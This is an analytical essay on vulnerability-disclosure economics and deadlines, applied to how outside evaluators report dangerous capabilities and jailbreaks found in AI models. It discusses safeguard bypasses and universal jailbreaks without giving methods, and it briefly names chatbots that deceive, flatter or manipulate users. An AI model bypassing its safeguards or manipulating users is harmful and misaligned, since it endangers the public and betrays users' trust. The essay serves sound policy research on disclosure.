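A shrewder vendor might refuse and write the patch only if the post appears. It would then pay the same 100 a little later, plus the cost of some bad publicity in between. If the bad publicity costs 60, the vendor will gamble unless it thinks publication is at least 50 per cent likely. Vendors that can patch within days of a Bugtraq post have the most to gain from waiting to see whether a finder will publish, which is one reason finders such as the L0pht benefited from a record of publishing.

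Different numbers could make the threat unnecessary or useless. If the vendor lost 120 instead of 40 from the hidden flaw, a polite email would be enough. If publication made users lose 600 instead of 350, because nobody could fix the flaw afterwards, a finder who cared about users would stay silent, and a vendor that knew this would do nothing.

### How long a deadline should be

The example leaves out time, though most arguments between finders and vendors have been about dates. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a body like CERT/CC that decides how long to protect a vendor from publication, and a vendor that then decides when to release its patch. A quick patch costs more to develop than a slow one. Users lose money while the flaw is unpatched, and lose it faster once the flaw is public.

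The vendor bears only part of the users' losses. Let C be the cost of the patch, L the users' losses, and λ the vendor's share of those losses, between 0 and 1. The vendor chooses the patch date that minimizes C + λL, but the date that minimizes C + L would be best for everyone as a group. The vendor therefore usually patches too late, and the coordinating body can speed up the patch by shortening the protected period.

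More invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. A patch released on day t costs 3,600/t, which is 120 on day 30 and 40 on day 90. Users lose 1 a day while the flaw is hidden and 5 a day while it is public and unpatched, and the vendor has to compensate them for a fifth of their losses.

| Deadline | Day the vendor patches | Users' losses | Cost of the patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134 | 134 | 27 | 161 |
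| 90 days | 90 | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| 60 days | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 30 days | 60 | 180 | 60 | 240 |
| Immediate publication | 60 | 300 | 60 | 360 |

Deadlines of 90 and 60 days make the vendor release its patch sooner, and users have the patch by the time the flaw becomes public. A 30-day deadline doesn't speed up the patch any further. The vendor would rather bear its share of the harm from a month of public exposure than work faster, so it still releases the patch on day 60, and users bear the rest of the harm. Immediate publication also produces a patch on day 60, but it does the most harm because the flaw is public for all 60 days.

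With these numbers, the best deadline is the day on which the vendor is only just willing to patch. In the model of Arora and colleagues, the patch and publication sometimes coincide like this, but sometimes it is better to publish a little before the patch is ready. Vendors usually argue that more time produces a better patch, but Arora and colleagues found that it doesn't always. The best deadline is shorter if some users can protect themselves with a workaround once they hear of a flaw. Workarounds can still raise the total loss, because users who have one leave the rest worse off.

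Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan reached a result less favorable to finders in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge* (2007). Under the best disclosure policy in their model, a single vendor always released a patch. The threat of publication wasn't the reason, because a vendor could have enough incentive to release one even with no time limit. The shop vendor whose hidden flaw costs it 120 is in a similar position. Finders need a threat only for flaws that vendors have too little incentive to patch otherwise, and no model can establish how many of those there are.

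In the model of Cavusoglu and colleagues, no policy could guarantee a patch from every vendor when several shared a flaw. When the best policy did get a patch from all of them, the policy's date fell between the dates that would have suited each vendor alone. The researchers also found that telling selected users early doesn't necessarily leave users as a whole better off, which bears on the 30-day privileges that Microsoft's coalition planned for its members and clients in 2001.

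### The search for a documented case

Finders told stories about vendors that ignored them until they published, and rarely argued from models. In January 2003 Paul Schmehl, a security officer at the University of Texas at Dallas, asked the Full-Disclosure mailing list for one documented case in which a vendor had refused to produce a patch, after proper notification, until someone released exploit code. The vendor had to have received the report in writing, replied to it, if only automatically, and had two weeks to respond. Schmehl said the claim had "the smell of urban legend", but didn't say that it had never happened.

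yossarian, who had edited a Dutch security e-zine, replied with four cases:

- Bank of America's online banking software stored users' login details on their own machines. The bank heard about this in June 2001 and hadn't fixed it by October.
- Computer Associates learned in October 1999 how to slip attachments past its email scanner. The finder went public a year later, with the flaw still open.
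- Novell denied in October 2000 that it was a security problem for its NetWare system to show server names and user accounts over the network.
- Lotus Notes didn't warn users when someone had tampered with a signed message. Lotus had heard about it several times by May 2000 and hadn't fixed it by October.

The cases yossarian described are decent evidence that vendors delayed acting on reports. They don't answer Schmehl, because yossarian didn't report a patch that followed the release of an exploit in any of them. yossarian also conceded that nobody could prove the vendors had been notified "properly", since the industry had never agreed on what that meant. The Solaris holes that RepSec reported in 1998 would have been a better answer, since by RepSec's account Sun's patch followed the Bugtraq post.

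*Full-Disclosure Wins Again* (twistedmoney99, 2007), posted on the news site Slashdot four years later, tells a tidier story. In March 2007 Seth Fogie reported many flaws in EZPhotoSales, a program for selling photographs online, and the vendor did nothing. At some point it said it wasn't sure it could fix everything "without a rewrite". In August a Bugtraq post pointed to an article describing the flaws, and a patch appeared several days later. twistedmoney99 thought the vendor had only needed some motivation.

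One reader doubted it, reasoning that the company had probably been working on the repair already, since it would otherwise have had to notice the post, test the flaws, design a solution and prepare an update in less than a week. Another reader suggested that the vendor might have blocked the published attack but left the underlying weakness in place, in which case the remark about a rewrite was true. Either could be right, and the dates alone don't show which.

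Many more stories like this would still be weak evidence, because people write up the cases in which publication seemed to work, and a vendor that was about to patch anyway looks the same as one that gave in to the threat.

### Patch times before and after publication

Economists at Carnegie Mellon University combined records of many flaws from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate how publication changed the chance that a vendor would patch an open flaw on any given day. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, estimated that publication raised this chance by 137 per cent and that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. In the journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) described the same effect as a rise of nearly two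 and a half times.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, that open-source projects were quicker than commercial companies, and that vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. They suggested that this last difference arose because CERT/CC had better contacts at the vendors and supplied useful analysis, but CERT/CC's practice of publishing on day 45 could explain it equally well.

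That habit makes the main estimate hard to interpret. From October 2000, a flaw that CERT/CC was keeping private had a date set for publication. The estimate therefore compares vendors whose flaw had become public with vendors who, in many cases, knew that theirs soon would. It measures what publication adds to a threat already in force, not how slowly vendors would have moved if nobody had been going to publish. The data also can't show when the threat worked perfectly, because a vendor who patches before the date is recorded as a private report with a prompt fix.

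Finders choose which flaws to publish, and this can also distort comparisons between published and private flaws. They may publish sooner when a vendor is slow, or keep the most dangerous flaws private, which vendors hurry to fix anyway. Either pattern would make publication look less effective than it is. The second came up in a 2016 post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, which revisited a public data set from Arora and colleagues covering 2001 to 2003. A simple plot in the post shows published flaws staying open longer than private ones, the opposite of what the finders believed.

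The blogger then fitted a statistical model to allow for severity and other differences, and concluded that private reports took 35 per cent longer to get a patch, or 63 per cent in a later version. That conclusion looks backwards, because a positive coefficient in this type of model means that the patch tends to come sooner, and the coefficient for private reports is positive on average. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source software are also positive, which fits the Carnegie Mellon studies, where vendors patched those flaws faster. Unless the blogger described the data coding the wrong way round, the model and the plot both show faster patches for private reports. The result also varies by year, since private reports of a flaw of average severity got faster patches in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003.

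The blogger called the model's quality "very poor", and it deserves less weight than the journal article. But it does make the two-and-a-half-fold estimate seem less certain. The direction of the effect in data from those years seems to depend on how the analyst adjusts for which flaws became public.

When one vendor patches a flaw that others share, attackers can study the patch and exploit the flaw in the others' products, so those vendors face publication on a date they don't control. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) estimated how patching speed varied with the number of vendors sharing a flaw. Vendors patched faster when direct rivals shared the flaw, as one would expect if customers can switch. They also patched faster when the flaw was shared by vendors in quite different markets, to whom no customer could switch. This second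 effect is some of the best evidence that the prospect of exposure by itself moves vendors, although a flaw that affects many products may also get more attention from everybody.

Project Zero made the same explicit threat to every vendor. In its 2019 account of its policy, the team counted 1,434 flaws since February 2015, when it introduced the 14-day extension. Vendors fixed 1,224 of them within 90 days and another 174 during the extension. The other 36, or 2.5 per cent, became public without a patch. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, according to the team's review of its 2019 to 2021 reports, *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (2022).

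Project Zero gave every vendor a deadline, so there is no comparison group. The team's researchers also write unusually good reports, and the large vendors that receive most of them were improving their security for other reasons over the same years. The totals do suggest, however, that vendors worked to the deadline. On day 90, 210 flaws were still open, and vendors fixed 83 per cent of those in the next 14 days. At the average pace of the first 90 days, they would have fixed about a quarter. Vendors had to promise a patch within those 14 days to get the extension, so many of these fixes must have been nearly finished. Even so, it is hard to explain such a rush without the deadline. The figures don't show how many of the flaws would have stayed open for a year without it.

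### Attacks after publication

The finder's threat is credible in the worked example because users lose less if the flaw is published than if it stays hidden. That difference depends on how attackers use the disclosure as well as on how much it speeds up patches.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, started with an attacker's chance of success. If a fraction n of all machines run the faulty software, and a fraction θ of those are patched, a random attack succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). Publishing a flaw tells more attackers about it and makes exploits easier to obtain, which raises the number of attacks. It also lets users take precautions, and if enough of them do, attackers have less to gain and may lose interest. A patch raises θ over time, but attackers may learn from it how the flaw works. Theory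 alone can't determine which effect is larger.

The study used 14 honeypots, which are computers connected to the internet as bait. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so attacks on it are easy to recognize. The study tracked 328 flaws through nine periods of five to seven days each, from November 2002 to December 2003, and classified each flaw in each period as secret, published without a patch, or patched. Only 44 of the flaws drew any attacks. Of the 2,952 attack counts, one for each flaw in each period, 153 were above zero.

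In 37 of the 153 cases, the flaw was still secret. That count is at least some evidence on the old Bugtraq argument over how much attackers already knew, since they were using some flaws months before anyone published them.

Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of publication in two main ways. They compared how average attacks changed from period to period for flaws in each group, and they ran a regression that allowed for fixed differences between individual flaws. The table of averages behind the first method contains some errors. In one step, attacks on published flaws fall from 2.24 a day to 0.28, but the change is recorded as a rise of 1.96. The middle column below corrects the arithmetic using their averages.

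| Change in a flaw's status | Change in attacks per machine per day, as printed | Corrected | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret to published without a patch | +0.74 | +0.27 | +0.11 |
| Published to patched | −0.48 | +0.02 | +0.17 |
| Secret to patched | +0.25 | +0.29 | +0.28 |

As printed, the results of the two methods disagree about whether a patch for a public flaw reduces attacks. After the correction, they roughly agree that publication modestly increases attacks and that a patch doesn't reduce them, at least on average. A third method, which accounts for the many zero counts and the passage of time, estimated that attacks fell by about 31 a day after a patch, a strangely large drop given that the average flaw drew less than one attack a day.

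Even the corrected 0.27 rests on very little evidence. Nearly all of that figure comes from the first five-day period, when secret flaws drew 2.38 attacks a day, with a margin of error almost as large. In the next period they drew 0.11. The study also contains little evidence about the weeks right after publication, the period that finders and vendors argue about. Every unpatched flaw that drew attacks after its publication had already been public for at least 95 days.

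Counts of attempted attacks also don't measure losses, because attacks on patched machines fail. Users can be better off even when attacks increase, if enough of them have installed the patch. Honeypots attract indiscriminate scanning but, as Arora and colleagues acknowledged, don't capture attacks aimed at a particular organization or attacks by its own employees.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through limited channels. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same.

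Whether that hurts users depends on what they do in the first days. Rockway remembered reading between classes about a serious hole in SSH, a program for logging in to a computer remotely. There was an exploit but no patch yet. Rockway logged in to the machine at home, switched SSH off, and found a patch available by the end of the day. Most users were probably slower. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher whom Arora and colleagues cite, found in 2003 that a large share of users still hadn't protected themselves weeks after the information came out.

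## Why publishing a dangerous capability is a weaker threat

After reading about the hole in SSH, Rockway could stay safe by turning the program off until the patch came. People who read that an AI model can help a beginner make a biological weapon can't protect themselves this way. The model runs on the developer's machines, any of the developer's customers could be the attacker, and the victims may never have used the model.

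Publishing a software flaw could reduce harm because users could use the details to protect themselves. Far fewer people can use the details of a dangerous capability for defence, and most of those people, such as the developer and government agencies, can get the details privately. This weakens most of the conditions that made the threat work on vendors. The extent depends largely on how much of the finding the evaluator would publish.

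### The verdict, the score, the method and the output

An evaluator might find that a chatbot with its filters off can guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work. The evaluator's file on this would have four parts.

The verdict is the one-sentence conclusion that the model can give a beginner serious help. The score is the measurement behind the verdict, such as 72 per cent on a test where specialists average 60. The method is how the evaluator got the model to perform, including the wording of the questions, any extra tools or training, and any trick for getting past refusals. The output is what the model wrote, which at worst is a set of usable instructions.

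The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Among the types he described are data hazards, which come from specific details such as a blueprint, and idea hazards, where a general idea is enough because a capable person can work out the rest. Sometimes just learning that something is possible helps an attacker. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a particularly potent idea, even if it was already public. Attackers must search through many options to find the good ones, and a list of what worries defenders most can save attackers a lot of time.

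The output is a data hazard. The method may be worse, because anyone with access to the same model can use the method to get answers to questions the evaluator never asked. The verdict and the score are mostly attention hazards. An attacker can learn from them that this model is worth trying, and could use a table of scores for several models to choose which to try first.

CERT/CC made a similar distinction in 2000, when it refused to distribute exploits. But a patch makes an exploit useless, whereas instructions for a weapon remain usable after the model that produced them is withdrawn.

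AI developers have sorted the parts of a finding in much the same way. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of leading developers, divides the contents of a biology evaluation into three tiers by who can receive them: the public, trusted networks such as government agencies and other developers, or only those responsible for dealing with the risk.

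| Part of the finding | What an attacker would gain | Who should see it, according to the Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | A reason to try this model | The public, unless the result itself is too sensitive |
| Score | A ranking of models or tasks | The public for overall accuracy, trusted networks for detailed analysis |
| Method | A way to get this output and more | The public for the general approach, trusted networks for the details, and only those responsible for a way to exploit a specific model |
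| Output | Usable instructions | Trusted networks or those responsible, if an example is hazardous |

The brief is most restrictive in the case that would give an evaluator leverage. If results show that a model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, the Forum would not tell the public which model it is. But the brief also favours naming any model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help. It is unclear which rule would apply to a publicly available model with such a weakness. The Forum's members have a reason to withhold the name, since they are the companies that such a report would embarrass, but there is also a real danger that naming a weak model would direct attackers to it.

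In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to publish more about their chemical and biological tests. Their standard has 28 reporting criteria, covering such things as the uncertainty in a score, how people did on the same test, and how the testers got the best performance out of the model. A developer can leave out details that would be dangerous in public and show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which vouches for them in the published report. One sample entry blanks out the pathogen and every step of the answer but gives the amount of missing text and the question's difficulty compared with the rest of the test, so a reader can judge the score without learning anything usable.

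Evaluators have not agreed on how much of their methods to publish. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluation bodies with ten members, including the UK, Japan and the European Union, discussed the problem in San Diego in 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share among the questions left open at that meeting. The network's later guide for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers steps from setting objectives to debugging the test code, but has no section on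 what to publish.

### The shop example, reworked for a model

The shop example can be adapted to a dangerous capability, again with invented numbers. Suppose the developer can remove the danger only by withdrawing the model, which would cost it 5,000 in lost sales. If the evaluator says nothing, the developer loses nothing and the public loses 500, which stands for a small chance of a very large disaster. If the evaluator publishes the method, the developer loses 1,000 in cancelled contracts and bad press. The public loses 5,000, because many more people can then use the method on this model or another like it.

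The evaluator threatens to publish the method unless the developer withdraws the model, and the developer refuses. Publishing would now raise the public's loss from 500 to 5,000, so an evaluator who cares about the public stays silent. The developer can predict this, so the threat isn't credible. Even if the evaluator were reckless enough to publish for certain, the developer would still refuse, because it would rather lose 1,000 from publication than 5,000 from withdrawing the model.

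Now suppose the evaluator threatens to publish only the verdict. The warning would let governments and laboratory suppliers take precautions that reduce the public's loss by 100, while the attention would lead to extra misuse that increases it by 60. The loss would fall from 500 to 460, so the evaluator would rather publish than stay silent, and the threat is credible. But the developer would lose only 200 from publication, so it won't spend more than that to prevent it.

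| | Shop flaw, full details | AI capability, method | AI capability, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's loss if the finder stays silent | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Public's loss if the finder publishes | 350 | 5,000 | 460 |
| Would the finder publish? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company's loss from publication if it does nothing | 300 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Cost of removing the danger | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
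| Would a certain threat make the company remove it? | Yes | No | No |

The threat of a verdict that would cost the developer 200 can still lead it to reduce the harm. If a filter costing 150 would reduce the public's loss to 300, the developer would add it to avoid the verdict. It would not add a better filter that cost 250 and reduced the public's loss to 100, although that filter would leave everyone together 100 better off than the first one.

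Even 200 is an upper limit, because it assumes that adding the filter spares the developer the whole loss. Evaluators usually want to publish their verdicts either way, and a report that a model could help build a weapon if its filter failed still looks bad. If that milder report costs the developer 80, the most it will pay for a filter is 120. The next model will probably have the capability too, so the developer may face the same demand at every release, whereas the shop vendor fixed its flaw permanently by adding the missing check.

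On these numbers, nobody should want the model withdrawn, since the developer would lose 5,000 to prevent a loss of 500. The worrying case is one where the public would lose 20,000 if the evaluator stayed silent. Withdrawal would then be well worthwhile, but the developer would still lose 5,000 by it. A graver verdict would presumably hurt the developer more than a mild one, but it would have to hurt 25 times as much to force a withdrawal.

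### Why one evaluator should hesitate to publish alone

The case for publishing the verdict depends on a difference of 40 between two rough estimates of harm. If the harm to the public from the extra attention is 110 instead of 60, publication makes things worse. Several evaluators may have the same finding, each with its own guess about that harm, and the finding becomes public if any one of them publishes it.

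*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem that the people most optimistic about publishing a secret can make the decision for everyone. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a small elite. Both the staff and the governments' scientists meant well, but the staff were more optimistic about publication.

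In their model, N people each estimate an action's value, V, and act if their estimate is positive. Each estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is below x. If V is negative, the probability that at least one person acts anyway is 1 − F(−V)^N. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, a single person would wrongly act about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person acts rises to about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

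People who understand this should require a higher estimated benefit before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the threshold for a case where the true values of possible actions are themselves spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. With two people, each should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. Suppose an evaluator's estimates of harm are typically off by 100, and the true values vary by as much. The estimated benefit of 40 is then only 0.4 on this scale, which is too little to justify publishing even if only one other evaluator has the same finding.

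The same calculation applied to people who found software flaws, but a patch limited how long a mistaken post could do damage. Nothing similar limits how long a published method can do damage, so an evaluator has more reason to be cautious. But a developer that knows an evaluator is this cautious has less reason to fear publication.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid this problem. The people involved can pool what they know, though that may mean sharing the information whose release is in dispute. They can also vote, act on how they think a vote would go, or defer to an institution. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help with making biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen risky papers and take outside advice.

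Giving everyone a veto would cause the opposite error, and too little would be published. If an evaluator, a developer and a government institute must all agree before a verdict appears, the most pessimistic of them decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise an objection to their own advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most of his colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. One of their replies is that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted Ellsberg to go ahead. They also admit it isn't clear that their principle would historically have done more good than harm. A later forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this admission.

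That reply also supports an evaluator who publishes a verdict that a model is dangerous, since most people at risk from the model would probably vote to know. Very few would vote for strangers to get the method, so the curse is a strong reason against an evaluator deciding alone to publish it, and a weaker reason against publishing the verdict.

### Reasons to think the threat is stronger than this

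Developers often publish such verdicts themselves. McCaslin and colleagues note that several leading companies regularly report the results of dangerous-capability tests when they release a model. If a company is willing to announce that its model has reached a worrying level, it must not consider the announcement very hazardous. That makes an evaluator's threat to publish a verdict more believable, but a developer that has already told the public about a capability loses little when an evaluator confirms it.

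An evaluator has more leverage when its findings contradict the developer's. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state in advance which scores would show that a model lacks a capability, and they warn that testing a model with its safeguards on can make it look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. If a company reports that its model scored too low to be dangerous, and an outsider then gets a much higher score with better prompting, this could cost the company far more than the 200 in the example, because customers and officials may have relied on its claim.

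But evaluators have less to contradict when a developer says little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50 per cent for its commitments to share test results. The company aimed to inform governments if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk, but it decided what to tell them and did not commit to publishing its evaluation reports when it released a model.

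A developer can usually remedy a dangerous capability if the model runs only on its own machines. It can filter the model's answers, restrict it to vetted customers or withdraw it, and the change reaches everyone at once. But filters and restrictions also turn away the vaccine researcher who pays for those answers, and if a rival's model is just as capable, withdrawing this one loses sales without protecting many people. If the developer has released the weights, it can't take back the copies people already have.

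The old Bugtraq argument for publishing, that attackers already know about the flaw, is weaker for dangerous capabilities. A state laboratory may know everything in an evaluator's file, but evaluators worry mainly about beginners, who by definition don't. The argument therefore works only if beginners already know the particular information being published. They may plausibly know the verdict on a popular chatbot, since anyone planning an attack would think of asking one, but they are much less likely to know a method that took specialists weeks to develop. Bostrom warns, however, that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can persuade an adversary that it is valuable.

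The old kind of threat works best with safeguard bypasses. A developer can often block a bypass with modest effort, and doing so makes the published wording much less useful. The developers' own information-sharing agreement, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, lists jailbreaks with other exploitable flaws and puts dangerous capabilities in a separate category. The Forum's reporting tiers would allow wider sharing of a specific weakness once the developer has fixed it, or after a preset time, such as 12 months. That resembles a disclosure deadline, but 12 months is about eight times as long as CERT/CC's 45 days.

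A bypass can still work after a fix, because the developer may block one wording and miss another. It may also work on other companies' models if nobody has told those companies about it. Even so, an evaluator who has found a bypass can make a threat much like RepSec's or Project Zero's, while one who has found a dangerous capability cannot.

### Two proposals for reporting AI flaws

Proposals for reporting AI flaws tend to use the same process for bypasses and dangerous capabilities. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the AI field adopt three conventions from software security: standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes run by developers, and legal protection for good-faith testers. A report would identify the system, explain the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policy it violates. Longpre and Appel add that developers often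 pay rewards only for security flaws, and should consider rewarding reports of safety and trustworthiness problems too.

According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, the proposal is also meant to track whether and how developers address outsiders' reports. A public record of unanswered reports could embarrass a developer without revealing any methods.

The follow-up proposal, *FLARE-AI*, surveys 12 existing reporting systems, four of them run by or for AI developers. Three of those four accepted reports of vulnerabilities, and the fourth accepted reports of safety incidents. A capability that nobody has misused yet isn't an incident, and it is hardly a vulnerability if the model is working as its developer intended, so an outsider who found one would have had trouble deciding which system to report it to.

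Longpre and colleagues respond by accepting reports of every kind of flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident. Anyone filling in their form first states whether the problem has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. These two answers sort reports into four types. For a dangerous capability that nobody has misused, the answers would be "no" and then "yes". They would be the same for a new jailbreak, so the two reports would presumably be handled the same way.

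That works well for the jailbreak. Its finder can send one report to every affected company, choosing recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, instead of filling in a separate form for each. But a report with steps for reproducing a dangerous capability contains the dangerous method, and each extra recipient could leak it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place could attract attackers. Their system stores nothing by default, and the person reporting decides who receives the report. Another of the opening questions stops any report that involves child sexual abuse material, since possessing the evidence can be illegal, but there is no similar check for weapon instructions.

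The consultations behind *FLARE-AI* also produced some evidence that publication still matters to the people who receive reports. They told Longpre and colleagues that knowing whether a finder had gone public, or was about to, was critical for setting priorities. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google included a question about this.

### Transluce's sixty days

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, gives much more weight to whether the developer can fix the problem. One of its stated aims is to give developers an incentive to do so. The policy counts a problem as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable, it gives malicious users meaningful help towards harm in the near term, and "a specific technical fix exists and is feasible to implement".

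Ordinary computer-security holes qualify. A small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards also qualify, such as universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, and jailbreaks that unlock help with biological or cyber attacks. A dangerous capability that can be removed only by withdrawing the product seems to fail the third test, unless withdrawal counts as a technical fix.

Transluce will generally tell the developer about a security vulnerability first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days, unless the two sides agree on a longer period and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem. The limit falls between CERT/CC's 45 days and Project Zero's current 90. It is less strict than Project Zero's because "generally" leaves Transluce room to wait. Project Zero gained its credibility by almost never waiting, and Transluce's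 policy is only three months old. If a flaw could affect other models, Transluce may warn their developers too, which reduces the risk that a patch in one product will expose the others.

Transluce puts most of what it studies, such as deception or flattery of users, in a separate class of behavioural flaws. It decides case by case whether to publish these and whether to warn the developer first. The decision depends on whether a fix exists or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, whether the developer is likely to act in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. Publishing that a chatbot manipulates its users gives attackers little help and may help customers choose a safer one. For this kind of flaw, publication can put pressure on a developer by threatening its sales, much as it did with software vendors.

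Under the policy's exceptions, Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone produce biological or chemical weapons. This applies especially to models with downloadable weights and others "where such flaws could not feasibly be patched". Most dangerous capabilities fall under this exception. Withholding them is sensible for public safety, but because Transluce may not publish, the 60-day deadline puts the least pressure on developers where the danger is hardest to remove.

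Transluce may also withhold some of the prompts that trigger a flaw and use them later to test the fix. If the developer has blocked only the examples in the report, its model will still fail on the withheld prompts.

In another exception, Transluce does not promise advance notice to a company that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers or that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy protecting them from legal action. Early notice gives a developer time to prepare a fix and a reply, so the prospect of losing it is a small threat. Unlike a threat to publish a weapon method, this is one Transluce could carry out, at least for flaws it would be willing to make public anyway.

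When a developer grants Transluce privileged access, the contract may prevent Transluce from following its own policy. Transluce then promises only to follow the spirit of the policy as far as the contract allows.

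## Whether evaluators are free to publish

In the 1990s, researchers could test Solaris or Microsoft's web server without anyone's consent. They could buy a copy, or use one their employer had bought, and look for flaws on a private machine. The licence might forbid taking the program apart, but the vendor usually learned about the testing only when a report arrived. By then the researchers had the evidence and could post it. A vendor that wanted to stop them had to go to court, or threaten to.

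An evaluator signs a contract before testing an unreleased AI model, so the developer can decide in advance what the evaluator may publish.

### Hewlett-Packard and Cisco

In July 2002 a member of SNOsoft, a small group of security researchers, posted an exploit on Bugtraq for Tru64 Unix, a Hewlett-Packard (HP) operating system. An HP vice president replied with a letter warning that the group could face fines of up to $500,000 and up to five years in prison. The letter relied partly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law against breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. After the press reported the threat, HP dropped it within days, promised not to use that law to stifle research, and never sued.

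Cisco went further against Michael Lynn, who worked for the security company Internet Security Systems (ISS). At the Black Hat conference in July 2005, Lynn planned to show how an attacker could run code on Cisco's routers, the machines that direct traffic across the internet. Cisco had released a fix for the underlying flaw that April. Shortly before the talk, Cisco and ISS tried to withdraw it, and Cisco had the slides torn out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway. The two companies sued him, and the next day he settled, accepting a permanent court order not to discuss the material. By then, copies of the slides were spreading online.

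HP's only leverage over the people it threatened was legal, and it backed down when the threat became an embarrassment. Cisco could also put pressure on Lynn through his employer, until he resigned. An AI evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement is still bound by it after resigning. A developer that enforced the agreement would also look more reasonable than HP did, because the evaluator had accepted its terms.

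These two cases probably make legal threats look weaker than they were. The cases became famous because the researchers had already published. If a researcher had received a letter like HP's before publishing and quietly given up, the public would not have heard about it.

### OpenAI's contract terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside organizations that test models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative and doesn't name the evaluators who signed them. The excerpts differ in an important respect, so the agreements can't all have the same terms.

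One excerpt lets the evaluator use its work for research and academic publication on three conditions. The use must not be commercial, it must not reveal OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and OpenAI must review and approve it in writing before any publication or disclosure. Confidential information includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the proposed publication date, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using such a model.

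Another excerpt is looser. It exempts noncommercial research from confidentiality if OpenAI has approved it in writing or the results come from OpenAI's generally available version. Confidentiality for other information ends two years after OpenAI disclosed it, unless it is a trade secret. The evaluator can also disclose what a law or court order requires, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding.

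Suppose that in March an evaluator tests a copy of a model with its safeguards removed and finds that the model can guide a beginner through difficult laboratory work. OpenAI launches the model in May with the safeguards on. Under the stricter terms, the evaluator needs written approval to publish anything about this, before or after the launch. Under the looser terms, the evaluator can publish what it gets from the May version, but that version refuses the laboratory questions. The March result came from a copy that never went on sale, so it stays confidential for two years or more, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times.

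So the evaluator is least free to publish the finding that would matter most. It could still threaten to publish without approval, but publishing would break its contract. OpenAI could sue, and other developers would hesitate to give that evaluator access. A developer with a signed agreement like this can reasonably think publication unlikely and ignore the threat.

An evaluator bound by these terms can still make two milder threats. Under the looser terms, it can promise to repeat its tests on the public version as soon as the model is launched. That threat is lawful, the launch gives it a natural deadline, and it suits a safeguard bypass, which works on the finished product. The evaluator can also refuse to put its name to the developer's account of its work. Developers like to cite outside testers in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its risks, but readers would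 notice a missing name only if they expected it.

An evaluator may also be unable to explain its silence, since the confidential information in one excerpt includes the terms of the agreement itself. OpenAI eased that problem somewhat by publishing the excerpts.

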